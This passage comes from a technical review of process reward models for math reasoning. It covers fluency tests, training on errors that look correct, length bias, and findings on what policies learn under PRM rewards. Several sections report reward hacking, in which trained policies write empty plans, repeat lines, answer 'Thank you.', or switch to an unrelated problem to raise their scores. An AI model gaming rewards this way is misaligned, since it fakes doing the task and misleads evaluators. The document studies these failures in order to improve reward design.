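Tiwari and colleagues conclude more broadly that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". Their edit tests do not establish this, because none of the eight edits was designed to make a solution less fluent. The reworded versions read about as smoothly as the originals, so a PRM that rewarded only fluency would give both the same score, and so would a PRM that ignored fluency. A proper test would compare valid steps in clumsy or ungrammatical prose with invalid steps in polished prose.

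The errors that PRMs catch are more direct evidence against the fluency label. A solution about Jeff's walk is equally fluent whether the question puts his workplace 3 or 8 miles away, but changing the distance lowers the solution's score from Qwen's PRM by 0.85. Most inserted assumptions also lower that PRM's score sharply, even though they are written in well-formed sentences. Fluency may contribute to these scores, but the model must also respond to something else.

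Evidence from outside mathematics also suggests that PRMs have learned to recognise mathematical mistakes in particular. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people mark the earliest error in solutions to science and logic problems, and kept 3,595 solutions on which most annotators agreed. PRMs missed errors more often than general language models did, while the general models more often reported errors that were not there. Most of the PRMs had trained only on mathematics, and they were much worse at finding errors in the new subjects. Fluent prose is much the same in biology and algebra, so a PRM that judged only fluency should have done about equally badly in both.

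The mix of errors may explain some of that gap. About 65% of the errors Sun and colleagues collected were logical, meaning the conclusion did not follow from the available information, and only 9% were miscalculations. PRMs might be weak at judging inferences in every subject, and more of the errors in mathematics might be of a kind they can check.

In an earlier version of their work, Tiwari and colleagues drew the narrower conclusion that PRMs can overlook logical errors when a solution keeps a fluent structure. That conclusion fits the results better, and it also fits the effect of imbalanced labels, which lead a PRM to accept a step unless it detects some sign of an error. A number that contradicts the question is one such sign, and an unexplained assumption often is too. A false rule in familiar language may show no sign that the PRM has learned to detect, so it passes. Fluent errors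 would then pass more often than clumsy ones because they are less likely to show such signs, even if the PRM gives no credit for fluency itself.

### Training on wrong steps that look right

If this account is right, PRMs need training examples in which correct and incorrect steps are worded alike. A PRM can't predict the labels of such examples from wording, so it can reduce the loss only by learning to use something else. Researchers have tried two ways of producing these examples.

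Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from chains of formal logic that a program has checked. They corrupt one step, then recompute every later step as if the corrupted conclusion were true, so the rest of the solution agrees with the error. For example, if exactly one of two statements is true and the first is false, the second must be true, but in the corrupted step it is false too. For errors of this kind, the program checks whether the new conclusion follows from the earlier steps and discards the example if it does. Chi and Wang translate the original and corrupted chains into ordinary language with the same names, setting and background, so the two should differ mainly in their reasoning.

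Training on 20,000 of these examples improved selection among eight solutions to logic problems. Compared with using the untrained model as the selector, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 0.528 to 0.591 with a Llama model and from 0.567 to 0.615 with a Qwen model. The best competing PRM in each family reached 0.575 for Llama and 0.610 for Qwen, which is 0.016 and 0.005 lower than the trained models. A perfect selector would have reached 0.860 with Llama and 0.800 with Qwen.

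The training carried over only weakly to mathematics. On *ProcessBench*, the Llama model's average F1 rose from 4.1 to 19.2. On the grade-school problems it reached 21.2, compared with about 68 for Zheng and colleagues' PRM trained on human labels, calculated from the accuracies they report. The planted errors also cover a narrow range, and more than half confuse "and", "or" and "exactly one of". Chi and Wang varied the number of examples but did not compare errors carried through consistently with the same errors left isolated, so it is unclear how much the consistency contributed.

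Chi and Wang also asked general language models to find the first unsupported step in 100 of their corrupted solutions. GPT-4o succeeded in 16.0% of cases, GPT-5 in 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 in 82.5%. The errors are therefore detectable from the text, even though nothing later in the solution reveals them. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of individual steps correctly, but it still sometimes failed to find the first unsupported one.

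*GPRM* (2026) also plants errors, including miscalculations, invalid inferences and contradictions of earlier conclusions. Its PRM takes the whole solution as input, including the steps after the one it is scoring. Those later steps could expose an error that leads to a contradiction, but would help less when the policy has kept them consistent with the error.

In the other approach, a second model learns to produce errors that the PRM misses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to rewrite correct steps from reference solutions. Each rewrite must stay close to the original in length, wording and meaning. The generator receives a reward of 1 if the rewrite is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if it is wrong and the PRM catches it, and −1 if it is still correct. The PRM receives 1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each incorrect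 one. The two models take turns training.

The generator's errors became subtler as training went on. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers on the die double; if it is even, the even numbers halve. The task is to find the chance of a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, its calculations were all correct, but it wrongly took the plain average of the chances of a 2 after an odd roll (2/6) and after an even roll (1/6), which gave 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct answer is (1/3)(2/6) + (2/3)(1/6) = 2/9.

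Juneja and colleagues used the resulting PRM to guide four solvers on five mathematics benchmarks. They reported an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest competing PRM, but the individual results they list give a mean gain of about 2.3 points. On the competition benchmark MATH500, the competing PRM did as well or better with all four solvers, so the improvement came mostly from problems outside the training set.

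The PRM also worked well as a reward. Training with it raised a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy from 76.8% to 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% with the competing PRM and 80.0% with a reward for correct final answers. The run against Skywork's PRM turned out very differently, but the conditions here were much easier. The Gemma policy could already solve most of the benchmark's problems, so training had good solutions to reinforce.

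Agrawal and colleagues warn that artificial edits can leave superficial traces that a PRM can use to spot errors, and that adversarial errors need filtering. In Juneja and colleagues' training data, the right steps came from reference solutions and the wrong ones from the generator, so the PRM could have learned partly to distinguish the two sources. That shortcut would not help it choose among steps from the same solver, so the gains in guided search suggest that it learned more than the shortcut. An automatic checker also labels the rewrites by comparing them with a single reference step, so it might mark a valid alternative as wrong.

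Some fluent errors still passed, especially theorems applied where their conditions fail. In one case, the solver had to prove that *a*/(1 + *a*²) + *b*/(1 + *b*²) + *c*/(1 + *c*²) is at most 3/2 for positive numbers that add up to 3. It used Jensen's inequality, which requires *x*/(1 + *x*²) to be concave, but this function is concave only up to √3, and one of the numbers may be larger. The PRM accepted this invalid proof. The inequality itself is true because no term can exceed 1/2.

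In another case, the solver applied the alternating series test to a series whose *n*th term is 1/√*n*, with a sign that changes only when *n* reaches a perfect square. The test does not apply, because the signs come in runs: three negative terms, then five positive, then seven negative. The PRM accepted this step too. The series diverges because every run sums to about 2 in absolute value, although Juneja and colleagues say it converges conditionally. They suspect that the PRM misses such errors because the generator, a fairly small model, rarely managed to produce them.

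## Do steps that restate the problem or repeat known facts earn credit?

Steps that restate the problem or repeat known facts do earn credit, and they should if the PRM measures validity. Step 1 of the shirt example only repeats information given in the problem, so it is valid even though it makes no progress.

A restatement should outscore most useful steps. Writing 0.8*p* = 40 takes an inference, and a PRM can rarely score an inference as certain to be correct. Suppose it gives the equation 0.95 and the restatement 0.99. A search that keeps the highest-scoring next step will choose the restatement, and the same choice may well come up at the following step.

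### Restating, repeating, planning and arguing in a circle

Researchers use "redundant" or "unnecessary" for kinds of steps that deserve different scores. A policy may restate the problem, as in step 1, or repeat an earlier step, such as by writing 0.8*p* = 40 twice. Both steps are valid but don't advance the solution.

A plan such as "next, solve the equation for *p*" is neither true nor false, but the PRM must still score it. A PRM that accepts any step without signs of an error will accept a plan. The plan "add 20% to the $40" states nothing false, but it describes the mistake in step 3 before the policy makes it and probably lowers the chance of success.

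A circular argument is a logical fault, so a PRM that measures validity should reject it. Suppose the policy writes that the original price was $48, so the discount was $8, and that adding $8 back to the $40 sale price gives $48. The arithmetic is right, but the $8 was calculated from the $48 it is supposed to prove, and the same argument would "prove" a price of $300.

### Plans without solutions

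Reinforcement learning can reveal which unproductive steps a PRM rates highly. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward that combined the correctness of its final answers with a PRM's step scores. After one pass through the training problems, the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%. When they rewarded only correct final answers, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 30.6%.

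One problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained policy's first five steps were "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". Each step only named a stage of the work, and the PRM scored all five between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps contained only an emoji or a single word, such as "nothing", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20.

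Gao and colleagues conclude that meaningless or unnecessary steps can earn high rewards. In this example, only the plans scored high. The PRM gave the nonsense low scores, but the policy still gained from writing it because the reward added up the step scores.

The training labels help explain why the plans scored so well. Gao and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each step and labelled the step right if any of them reached the correct answer. If the sampling model solves a problem 30% of the time and an empty plan doesn't change that, the plan has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of being labelled right, because only one of the eight continuations has to succeed.

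Another reward gave nothing for scores above a threshold and penalized scores below it. Accuracy then reached 30.3%, almost the same as with rewards for final answers alone. So most of the harm came from the credit for steps scored above the threshold.

Human labels do not prevent this. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human-labelled PRM800K dataset and used it to train several Qwen policies. In one solution they analyse, the PRM gave the first three steps, which they class as "thinking", scores of 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and gave negative scores to the incorrect steps in the attempted solution. These judgments were reasonable, but they made planning safer than solving, because a vague plan, unlike a calculation, cannot be wrong.

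Policies trained on the sum of these scores learned to write plans without solving the problem. Asked to compute 1/cos² 10° + 1/sin² 20° + 1/sin² 40°, which equals 12, one policy wrote seven steps with headings, including proposals to combine constant terms and apply known identities. It quoted a few identities but never put in the numbers, and its last step only proposed adding up the results. The average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy over five benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by training step 80.

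### Careful reading, then a wrong answer

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a pattern closer to step 1 of the shirt example, in problems that come with diagrams or charts. The researchers trained two policies, each with a different way of combining PRM scores with a reward for correct final answers. Both did worse on 500 test problems than a policy trained on final answers alone. They often read the given conditions thoroughly and then made a wrong decision.

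In one problem, the angles AOB, BOC and COD are in the ratio 2:3:4. The lines OM and ON bisect AOB and COD, and the angle MON is 84°. Before its mistake, the policy only restated the ratio and the bisectors and gave a plan to set up an equation. It then took two ninths of 84° and answered 18.66° for AOB. But MON includes only half of AOB and half of COD, so 84° corresponds to 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 parts, and AOB is 28°.

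The paper gives no scores for that solution, but it does for two solutions to a problem about a circle. Both begin by restating what is given. The restatement scored 0.93 in the solution that reached the right answer, 50°, and 0.99 in the one that reached 65°. The 0.99 was the highest score for any step in either solution, as no step in the correct one scored above 0.98.

The PRM still ranked the right solution higher, because the last four steps of the wrong one scored only 0.46 to 0.67. High scores for restatements may therefore do little harm in Best-of-N, where most candidates open similarly and the later steps determine the ranking. They matter more in reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to write steps that score well and neglect the ones that determine the answer.

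### Repeated lines

Gao and colleagues tested repetition by adding lines to a finished solution. Repeating a middle step, or appending lines such as "Step done", greatly increased the total reward. We can infer little from this about the added lines' scores, since any score above zero increases a total. But repeating the final answer enough times raised the average step score above that of the original solution, which can happen only if the repeats scored higher on average than the original steps.

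In Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), *Linking Process to Outcome*, policies learned to repeat themselves during training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on PRM scores alone and measured how much of its text was repeated:

repeat score = 1 − (distinct word sequences / all word sequences)

The repeat score was the larger of two values, one calculated for two-word sequences and one for three-word sequences. During training, the reward rose quickly, accuracy fell and the repeat score came close to its maximum of 1.

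In one problem, the fourth and sixth terms of an arithmetic sequence add up to 18, and the task is to find the sum of the first nine terms. The policy correctly derived that the fifth term is 9, which makes the answer 9 × 9 = 81. It then made an error, started again and wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms:" several times without calculating anything. In a problem about counting residents, it began to repeat an instruction to find the maximum and minimum of a function that appears nowhere in the problem.

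That instruction is not a known fact, so even a PRM that measures validity should not score it highly. Zhang, Shan and colleagues report the total reward but no scores for the repeated lines, so the PRM may have overrated them, or many low scores may have added up, as they did for the nonsense in Gao and colleagues' example.

Their remedy is a PRM that estimates *h*, the chance that a step introduces the first error if everything before it is right. The reward for the step is log(1 − *h*), which is never above zero. A repetition with no chance of introducing an error earns zero, so the policy gains nothing by adding more. Accuracy on MATH500 was 77.8% after training with this reward and 71.6% after training with the ordinary PRM. Cheng and colleagues measured 71.8% for the same model before training, so training with the ordinary PRM apparently didn't improve its accuracy.

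Removing the credit for repetition was not enough by itself. Zhang, Shan and colleagues also used the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's score as a reward, which likewise can't exceed zero. The policy's solutions became very short, and their accuracy was 71.4%.

A reward for correct answers does not always stop repetition either. In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores and combined them with a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems. At training step 361, the policy began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions with correct answers, and by step 365 its accuracy had collapsed. The PRM did not detect the repetition, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the absence of such text from its training data. When they gave repetitive solutions no reward for a correct answer, the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that their repetition measure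 missed.

### Saying almost nothing

Policies can also earn high scores with a single empty step. In another version of Cheng and colleagues' training, the lowest step score approximately determined the reward, so extra steps could not add to it. The 7-billion-parameter policy did well at first, reaching an average accuracy of 49.3%. Around training step 270, however, it began to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, and its reward from the PRM rose while its accuracy fell sharply.

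The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against Qwen's PRM collapsed in a similar way. Its solutions shrank to one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The researchers call this "vacuous safety" because the policy avoids errors by saying nothing substantive. The reward was the lowest step score, so adding a step could never raise it, and a real attempt at such hard problems would usually have risked a low score.

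These collapses are clearer evidence about step scores than the runs that added scores up, because the reward for a one-step solution is that step's score. The PRM must therefore have given the empty sentence a high score.

It is less clear whether the PRM overrated the promise to work step by step. Cheng and colleagues point out that their PRM's input is only the text so far, so its score can't reflect the fact that nothing will follow. The promise is worthless as a complete answer but harmless as the start of a solution, and the PRM scores it as a start. The score for "Thank you." is harder to defend, because the phrase doesn't follow from the problem and contributes nothing even as an opening.

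Cheng and colleagues largely solved the problem by adding a reward for correct final answers on about 800 of their 8,000 training problems, this time without doubling the PRM scores. Training remained stable, and average accuracy reached 53.3%.

### Redundant and circular steps in PRMBench

Training results depend on how researchers turn step scores into a reward. *PRMBench* avoids this complication. Song and colleagues group redundancy and circularity as "simplicity", and the table compares these two categories with the four categories for unsound reasoning. The scores are out of 100 and come from Cheng and colleagues.

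| PRM | Redundant and circular steps | Unsound steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 7B | 59.6 | 68.5 | 8.9 |
| Cheng and colleagues' PRM | 52.2 | 70.2 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 52.1 | 71.0 | 18.9 |
| RLHFlow 8B | 47.6 | 57.5 | 9.9 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 47.1 | 45.7 | −1.4 |

Four of the five PRMs did worse on redundant and circular steps than on unsound ones. The gap is widest for Qwen's PRM and the one Cheng and colleagues trained, both designed to measure validity. This is consistent with these two models accepting redundant steps because the steps are true. Skywork's PRM, which estimates the chance of success, has a gap half as wide. Math-Shepherd's has almost no gap, but it did badly on both kinds of fault. These results can't establish the cause, because there are only five models and they differ in size, training data and cut-off.

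The combined figure also mixes circular arguments, which a PRM should reject, with repetitions that may be true. Separate figures would show how much of the weakness comes from failing to reject circular arguments.

PRMs can learn to mark such steps down, as PRISM's gains in these two categories show.

### When restating helps

One defence of giving restatements high scores is that a true step deserves a high score if the process reward model is supposed to measure validity. On this view, the mistake is treating those scores as a measure of progress. This defence doesn't justify high scores for circular arguments, text from another problem or empty courtesies.

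Restating can also help the policy. A language model writes each word based on the text before it, so a line that collects the relevant quantities from a long problem may make the next inference easier. Setlur and colleagues allow for this possibility. Cheng and colleagues observe that high-scoring patterns are not always harmful, though their examples are backtracking and verification rather than restatement.

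When a problem includes a picture, restating it is a substantive step, because the policy can misread the picture. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* trains its PRM to reject about 302,000 solutions in which a language model planted misread angles, coordinates or chart values. Without these examples, accuracy with the best of 32 solutions fell from 87.2% to 83.2% on one set of geometry problems, and by about one point or less on two other benchmarks. The smaller training set may account for some of the loss, but it is still useful for a PRM to check what the policy has read from a diagram.

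Researchers could test whether a restatement is useful by comparing how often continuations reach the correct answer with the restatement, without it, and with neutral text of the same length in its place. The neutral text controls for the possibility that any extra text helps. Even a valid restatement deserves a high progress score only if it raises the success rate above both alternatives.

The difference may be small, so detecting it takes many samples. If step 1 raises the chance of solving the shirt problem from 0.70 to 0.75, researchers would need about 1,250 continuations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level. Gao and colleagues used eight continuations to label a step, which is too few to detect it, but pooling results from many problems would make the test practical.

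The same pairs would also test the PRM. A PRM that measures validity should give useful and idle restatements similar scores, while one that measures progress should score the useful ones higher. The training experiments can't settle this. Their policies wrote idle steps instead of a solution, so their falling accuracy does not show that a line like step 1 is wasted when a real solution follows it.

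## Do phrases that sound like checking or confidence raise scores?

The phrase "let me double-check" only introduces a check. In step 4 of the shirt example, the comparison that follows it could not have caught the error, but taking 20% off the $48 would have. A marker such as "clearly" expresses certainty without mentioning a check.

A PRM should give credit for the subtraction, because it exposes the error, and ignore the wording around it. Adding "Clearly" to "*p* = 48" doesn't make it any less wrong. There is little direct evidence on whether trained PRMs score steps this way. The closest test isolates confidence markers but mixes checking phrases with restatements, and much of the other evidence is about model judges rather than PRMs.

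### The EST-PRM stress test

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) altered finished solutions and scored them again with five PRMs. A Llama model wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 problems: 400 at grade-school level, 400 from the competition set MATH-500 and 200 from *PRMBench*. The researchers had the model plant an error in the middle of half the solutions, then removed unusable ones, leaving 4,687.

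They made three changes that should not affect whether a solution is right. The first put a confidence marker, such as "clearly", "obviously" or "by definition", before every step. The second added lines that paraphrase the work so far, starting with phrases such as "Let me restate what we have so far" or "Before continuing, I'll verify the current state". The third reordered steps that do not depend on each other.

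Each solution's score was the average of its step scores. The table gives the correlation between score and correctness before any change, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The other columns show how much each change lowered that correlation, followed by the share of solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth. A minus sign means the correlation improved.

| Model | Correlation before | Confidence markers | Added lines | Reordered steps |
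|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.011; 6.5% | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 0.015; 13.9% | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.020; 9.5% | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.010; 8.1% | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | 0.002; 2.8% | −0.059; 1.9% | −0.014; 1.4% |
| Llama 8B as judge | 0.340 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

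Confidence markers affected the correlation least in all five PRMs. Shihab and colleagues report the average change in score only for Math-Shepherd, where the markers lowered scores slightly, by 0.003. Neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.012, about as much as the markers did, so the confident tone seems to have reduced the correlation no more than other extra words would.

The shares of raised scores leave out the scores that fell, so they can look more worrying than the averages. If markers moved scores up and down at random, some would rise by a tenth even if the average didn't change. With added lines, 22.4% of Math-Shepherd's scores rose by more than a tenth, while the average fell by 0.027.

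Shihab and colleagues also derive how much random movement it would take to explain a given loss of correlation. Let *V* be the variance of the original scores and *N* the variance of the noise that a change adds. If the noise is unrelated to correctness and to the original scores, then

new correlation = old correlation × √(*V* / (*V* + *N*))

Confidence markers reduced the correlation most for Skywork's PRM, from 0.412 to 0.392. By this formula, *N* is about a tenth of *V*, so scores typically moved by about a third of the ordinary spread between solutions. That is a fair amount for words that add no mathematics. But this kind of noise makes the scores less reliable without making them too high on average.

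Some of the score changes may be justified. The paper's example of an altered step, "By definition, *b* = 5 − 1 = 4", gives a false reason for a true result, so a strict PRM could reasonably score it lower.

### Added lines and reordered steps

The added lines had a much larger effect, raising nearly half of the scores from Qwen's PRM by more than 10%. Scores can't exceed 1, so these solutions must have started below 0.91, and many of them were probably wrong.

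This still doesn't show that the PRM overrates promises to verify. Only some of the added lines mention verification, and all of them go on to paraphrase earlier work. The paraphrase may earn the score by itself, as restatements do elsewhere. Averaging then does the rest. If a solution has *k* steps and someone adds *m* lines without affecting the other scores, then

change in average = *m*/(*k* + *m*) × (average score of added lines − average score of original steps)

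Suppose the five steps of a wrong solution average 0.6. Adding two true restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.7. No line is overrated for validity, but the wrong solution scores higher. Using the lowest step score instead of the average, as Tiwari and colleagues did for Qwen's PRM, would remove this effect. The damage was greater on grade-school problems, whose solutions are shorter, so each added line has more weight in the average.

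Math-Shepherd's lower average suggests it scored the added lines below the surrounding steps. RLHFlow's scores also rarely rose, but they had so little relation to correctness at the start that the added lines could hardly weaken it.

Reordering did the most harm to Math-Shepherd and Skywork's PRM. Part of the rise in their scores could be legitimate if the scores predict the chance of success, because moving a decisive step earlier raises that chance at every later point, and so raises the average. Some reordered solutions may also have deserved lower scores. In a sample of 500 altered solutions, annotators found faults in 11.3% of the reordered ones, compared with 1.1% of those with confidence markers.

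No change lowered the correlation of the Llama judge, which reads the whole solution and gives one verdict, by more than 0.014. Shihab and colleagues tried using it as a safeguard for Math-Shepherd by taking the lower of the two scores and flagging solutions whose score still rose. This caught 19% of the padded solutions and 34% of the reordered ones, and wrongly flagged 5–6% of unaltered ones.

### What policies learn to write

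If a reward overrates checking phrases, a policy trained on it should learn to write more of them. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on final answers alone and another on final answers plus a process reward. On OlympiadBench problems that both policies solved, explicit verification appeared in 22.7% of the first policy's solutions and 47.7% of the second's.

The paper's "process reward model" is what this report calls a model judge. GPT-OSS-20B, a general language model, reads the problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution, then grades the whole solution 0, 0.5 or 1. Only solutions with the right final answer can gain from a high grade. The result therefore can't show how a trained PRM scores an individual checking step.

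The paper's example also contains a real check. Both policies solve log₂(log₂(2*x* − 2)) = 2 and get *x* = 9. The policy trained with process grades then substitutes 9 back into the equation and finds that 2*x* − 2 is 16, log₂ 16 is 4 and log₂ 4 is 2. A wrong value of *x* would have failed this test, so it is not a mistake to give a higher grade for including it.

Tan and colleagues attribute the habit to higher grades for solutions that verify their answers. Their comparison with human graders helps show whether such grades are deserved. It covers 332 correct answers from the policy before training, 113 of which contained a verification phrase. The judge gave the answers with a phrase an average of 0.88 and the others 0.84, while people gave them 0.86 and 0.83. The judge's gap is only 0.01 larger than the human one, a difference within rounding error. People may be swayed by the same phrases,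 though, and the comparison does not include solutions from the trained policy.

When Tan and colleagues made the judge's grade the only reward, the policy found a way to earn undeserved credit other than appearing to check its work. Its grades rose to the maximum while its accuracy on OlympiadBench fell to 2.4%. One problem asked for every positive integer *n* such that *n*² + 1 divides *n*! + 1. In all three samples, the policy began sensibly, then switched to an unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and solved it. Adding checking phrases would have been much easier, so they were probably not this judge's main weakness.

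Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained policies on step-level PRMs and counted reflective expressions per 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model writes). The count rose steadily along with accuracy when they used their own reward, which is based on the chance *h* of a first error. It grew little or not at all when they used an ordinary PRM or one trained to rank steps.

This is weak evidence against the idea that ordinary PRMs overrate such expressions. The policies trained on those PRMs had already learned to raise their reward by repeating themselves, so they had little need to use these expressions too. Repetition also lengthens the text, which lowers the number of expressions per 1,000 tokens. And the count is a crude measure of checking, because the list includes "however" and "alternatively" as well as "let's verify" and "rethink".

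The way training uses a PRM's scores can evidently determine whether a policy produces reflective expressions, so the rise under the new reward doesn't show that its PRM favours them either. When the researchers kept that PRM but used 1 − *h* as the reward instead of log(1 − *h*), the solutions became shorter and the reflective expressions disappeared.

### Reflective phrases and model judges

Phrases that imitate reflection affect model judges. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose the better of two answers. Putting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers made judges from the DeepSeek family favour the later one. The researchers suspect that these judges treat the earlier answer as a stage in the reasoning and the later one as its conclusion.

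Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, tested similar phrases on 17 models, always with the right answer first and the wrong one second. On pairs where the right answer is the one people prefer, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points in the worst cases. OpenAI's o1, for instance, dropped from 79% to 65%. On factual questions, accuracy usually fell by 2 to 9 points.

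However, the phrase was not part of either answer, so these judges were not crediting a solution for appearing to check itself. They favoured the answer that came after the phrase, and accuracy would presumably have risen if the right answer had been second. A PRM has no second answer to favour. The nearest equivalent would be a higher score for the step that follows "wait, let me think", which neither study measured.

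Another test by Wang, Tang and colleagues addresses the question more directly and suggests the opposite. They put the two answers in random order and added an argument for the wrong one. Some arguments were bare endorsements, such as a claim that most experts agree. Others imitated reflection by first favouring the right answer and then reconsidering. On the preference pairs, models trained to reason at length kept their original choice 40% of the time after an endorsement and 60% of the time after fake reflection. Reflective wording did not make a bad argument especially persuasive here, though the two kinds of argument differed in content as well as tone.

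### Do checks change the answer?

Even a correct check may do nothing for the solution if the policy ignores it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step affects a model's answer. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, stopped the reasoning there and made the model answer at once. They then recorded the probability of the answer that the model had given after its full, unaltered reasoning. A step's influence is the average of two differences:

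influence = ½ (|*P*₁ − *P*₂| + |*P*₃ − *P*₄|)

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities with the step intact and altered when the earlier steps are intact. *P*₃ and *P*₄ are the same two probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. If a correct solution to the shirt problem ends with "0.8 × 50 = 40, as required", the difference between *P*₁ and *P*₂ shows whether the model relies on this line when the earlier steps are intact. The difference between *P*₃ and *P*₄ shows whether the line can bring the model back to $50 when the earlier numbers are altered.

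Many steps had almost no influence. On MATH problems, influence was 0.005 or less for nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier numbers and left a correct check in place, but the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. In another, the model used the check and recovered.

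Removing the least influential half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on reasoning shortened this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average solution length fell from 732 tokens to 488.

A check with low influence can still be useful. A check on a right answer can only confirm it, so altering that check may change very little. Checks are useful when the answer is wrong, and only the second difference tests anything like those cases. The edits also change numbers, so the method is better suited to checks that contain a calculation than to a bare "let me double-check". If the policy ignores a true check, a high score for that check is too high only if the score is meant to measure progress.

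*First Try Matters* (2025) compares the accuracy of eight models' first answers with that of their final answers, and concludes that the first answer is what matters. The models also reflected more on easier problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what one would want from a method of catching mistakes.

That pattern suggests one way a PRM could learn to overrate checking phrases. If policies check their work most on easy problems, which they usually solve, the phrases will accompany right answers in the training data even when the checks change nothing. A PRM trained to predict success might then reward the phrases, even though the answers were right because the problems were easy. This would matter most in Best-of-N, where every candidate answers the same problem and the phrase may not help identify which one is right. None of these studies tested that explanation. Researchers could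 do so by adding EST-PRM's verification line without its paraphrase and comparing the change in score for right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

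## Do length and layout raise scores, and what do the models' internals show?

A PRM has a length bias if it scores the same step higher when the policy uses more words for it. Writing step 3 of the shirt example twice leaves it just as wrong, so its score should not rise. Shihab and colleagues found that a different change, adding new lines, raised many of the average scores from Qwen's PRM.

*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested for length bias by having the same PRM score original and lengthened versions of steps. The researchers lengthened a step by writing it twice or by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it in more words, with instructions to keep any mistakes. The longer versions tended to score higher. In a manual check of 300 rewritten pairs, 95.3% kept their meaning. The researchers suspect that PRMs learn the bias from their training labels, because very short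 steps often fail to convey valid reasoning.

They plot scores against lengths but don't report the average change in score, so we can only judge the size of the effect indirectly, from the solutions a PRM selects. They also don't separate wordier rewrites from duplicated steps. Separating them would have been useful because a wordier rewrite may deserve a slightly higher score for spelling out a reason that the original left implicit, while a duplicated step never deserves one.

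### Correcting for length

CoLD, the correction that the paper is named after, combines a length penalty with a second model, the bias estimator. Let *r* be the PRM's score, *s* the estimator's output (between 0 and 1) and *ℓ* the step's length in tokens. Then

corrected score = (*r* − *c*)*s* − *αℓ*

where *c* and *α* are constants that the researchers choose. They train the estimator, a small language model, to give outputs that correlate with length. To stop it from judging the meaning, they randomly shift the code numbers of the input tokens, which swaps words for unrelated ones. In the full version they also retrain the PRM, with an extra term in the loss that penalizes any correlation between its scores and length.

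The table shows Best-of-16 results for solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over competition problems and a set of altered grade-school problems. The researchers trained the PRM on PRM800K.

| Scoring method | Accuracy (%) | Length of chosen solution (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| PRM alone | 57.9 | 440 |
| With length penalty | 58.2 | 398 |
| With bias estimator | 58.2 | 414 |
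| With both | 60.1 | 315 |
| With both, PRM retrained | 61.5 | 258 |

Half of the 16 candidates were lengthened versions of the other half, so choosing an original over its copy gives a shorter solution that is equally correct. The drop in length could therefore come entirely from choosing originals over copies, whereas a gain in accuracy requires choosing a different solution. The 2.2-point accuracy gain without retraining is the clearer evidence that length had distorted choices between different solutions, since retraining may improve the PRM in other ways.

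The gains were smaller elsewhere. The full method added 1.1 points for each of two weaker solvers. Without retraining, the correction raised accuracy on the Llama solutions from 59.5% to 61.7% with Qwen's PRM, but only from 59.4% to 59.9% with Math-Shepherd's. A fourth PRM, EurusPRM, did slightly worse with the correction on solutions from one of the weaker solvers.

The retrained PRM also did well on *ProcessBench*, whose solutions were not deliberately padded. Its average F1 was 60.9, compared with 56.5 for a PRM built from the same language model and human labels. The advantage was only 0.4 points on grade-school problems but 7.0 on Omni-MATH. Different teams trained the two PRMs, so the length correction may not account for all of the difference.

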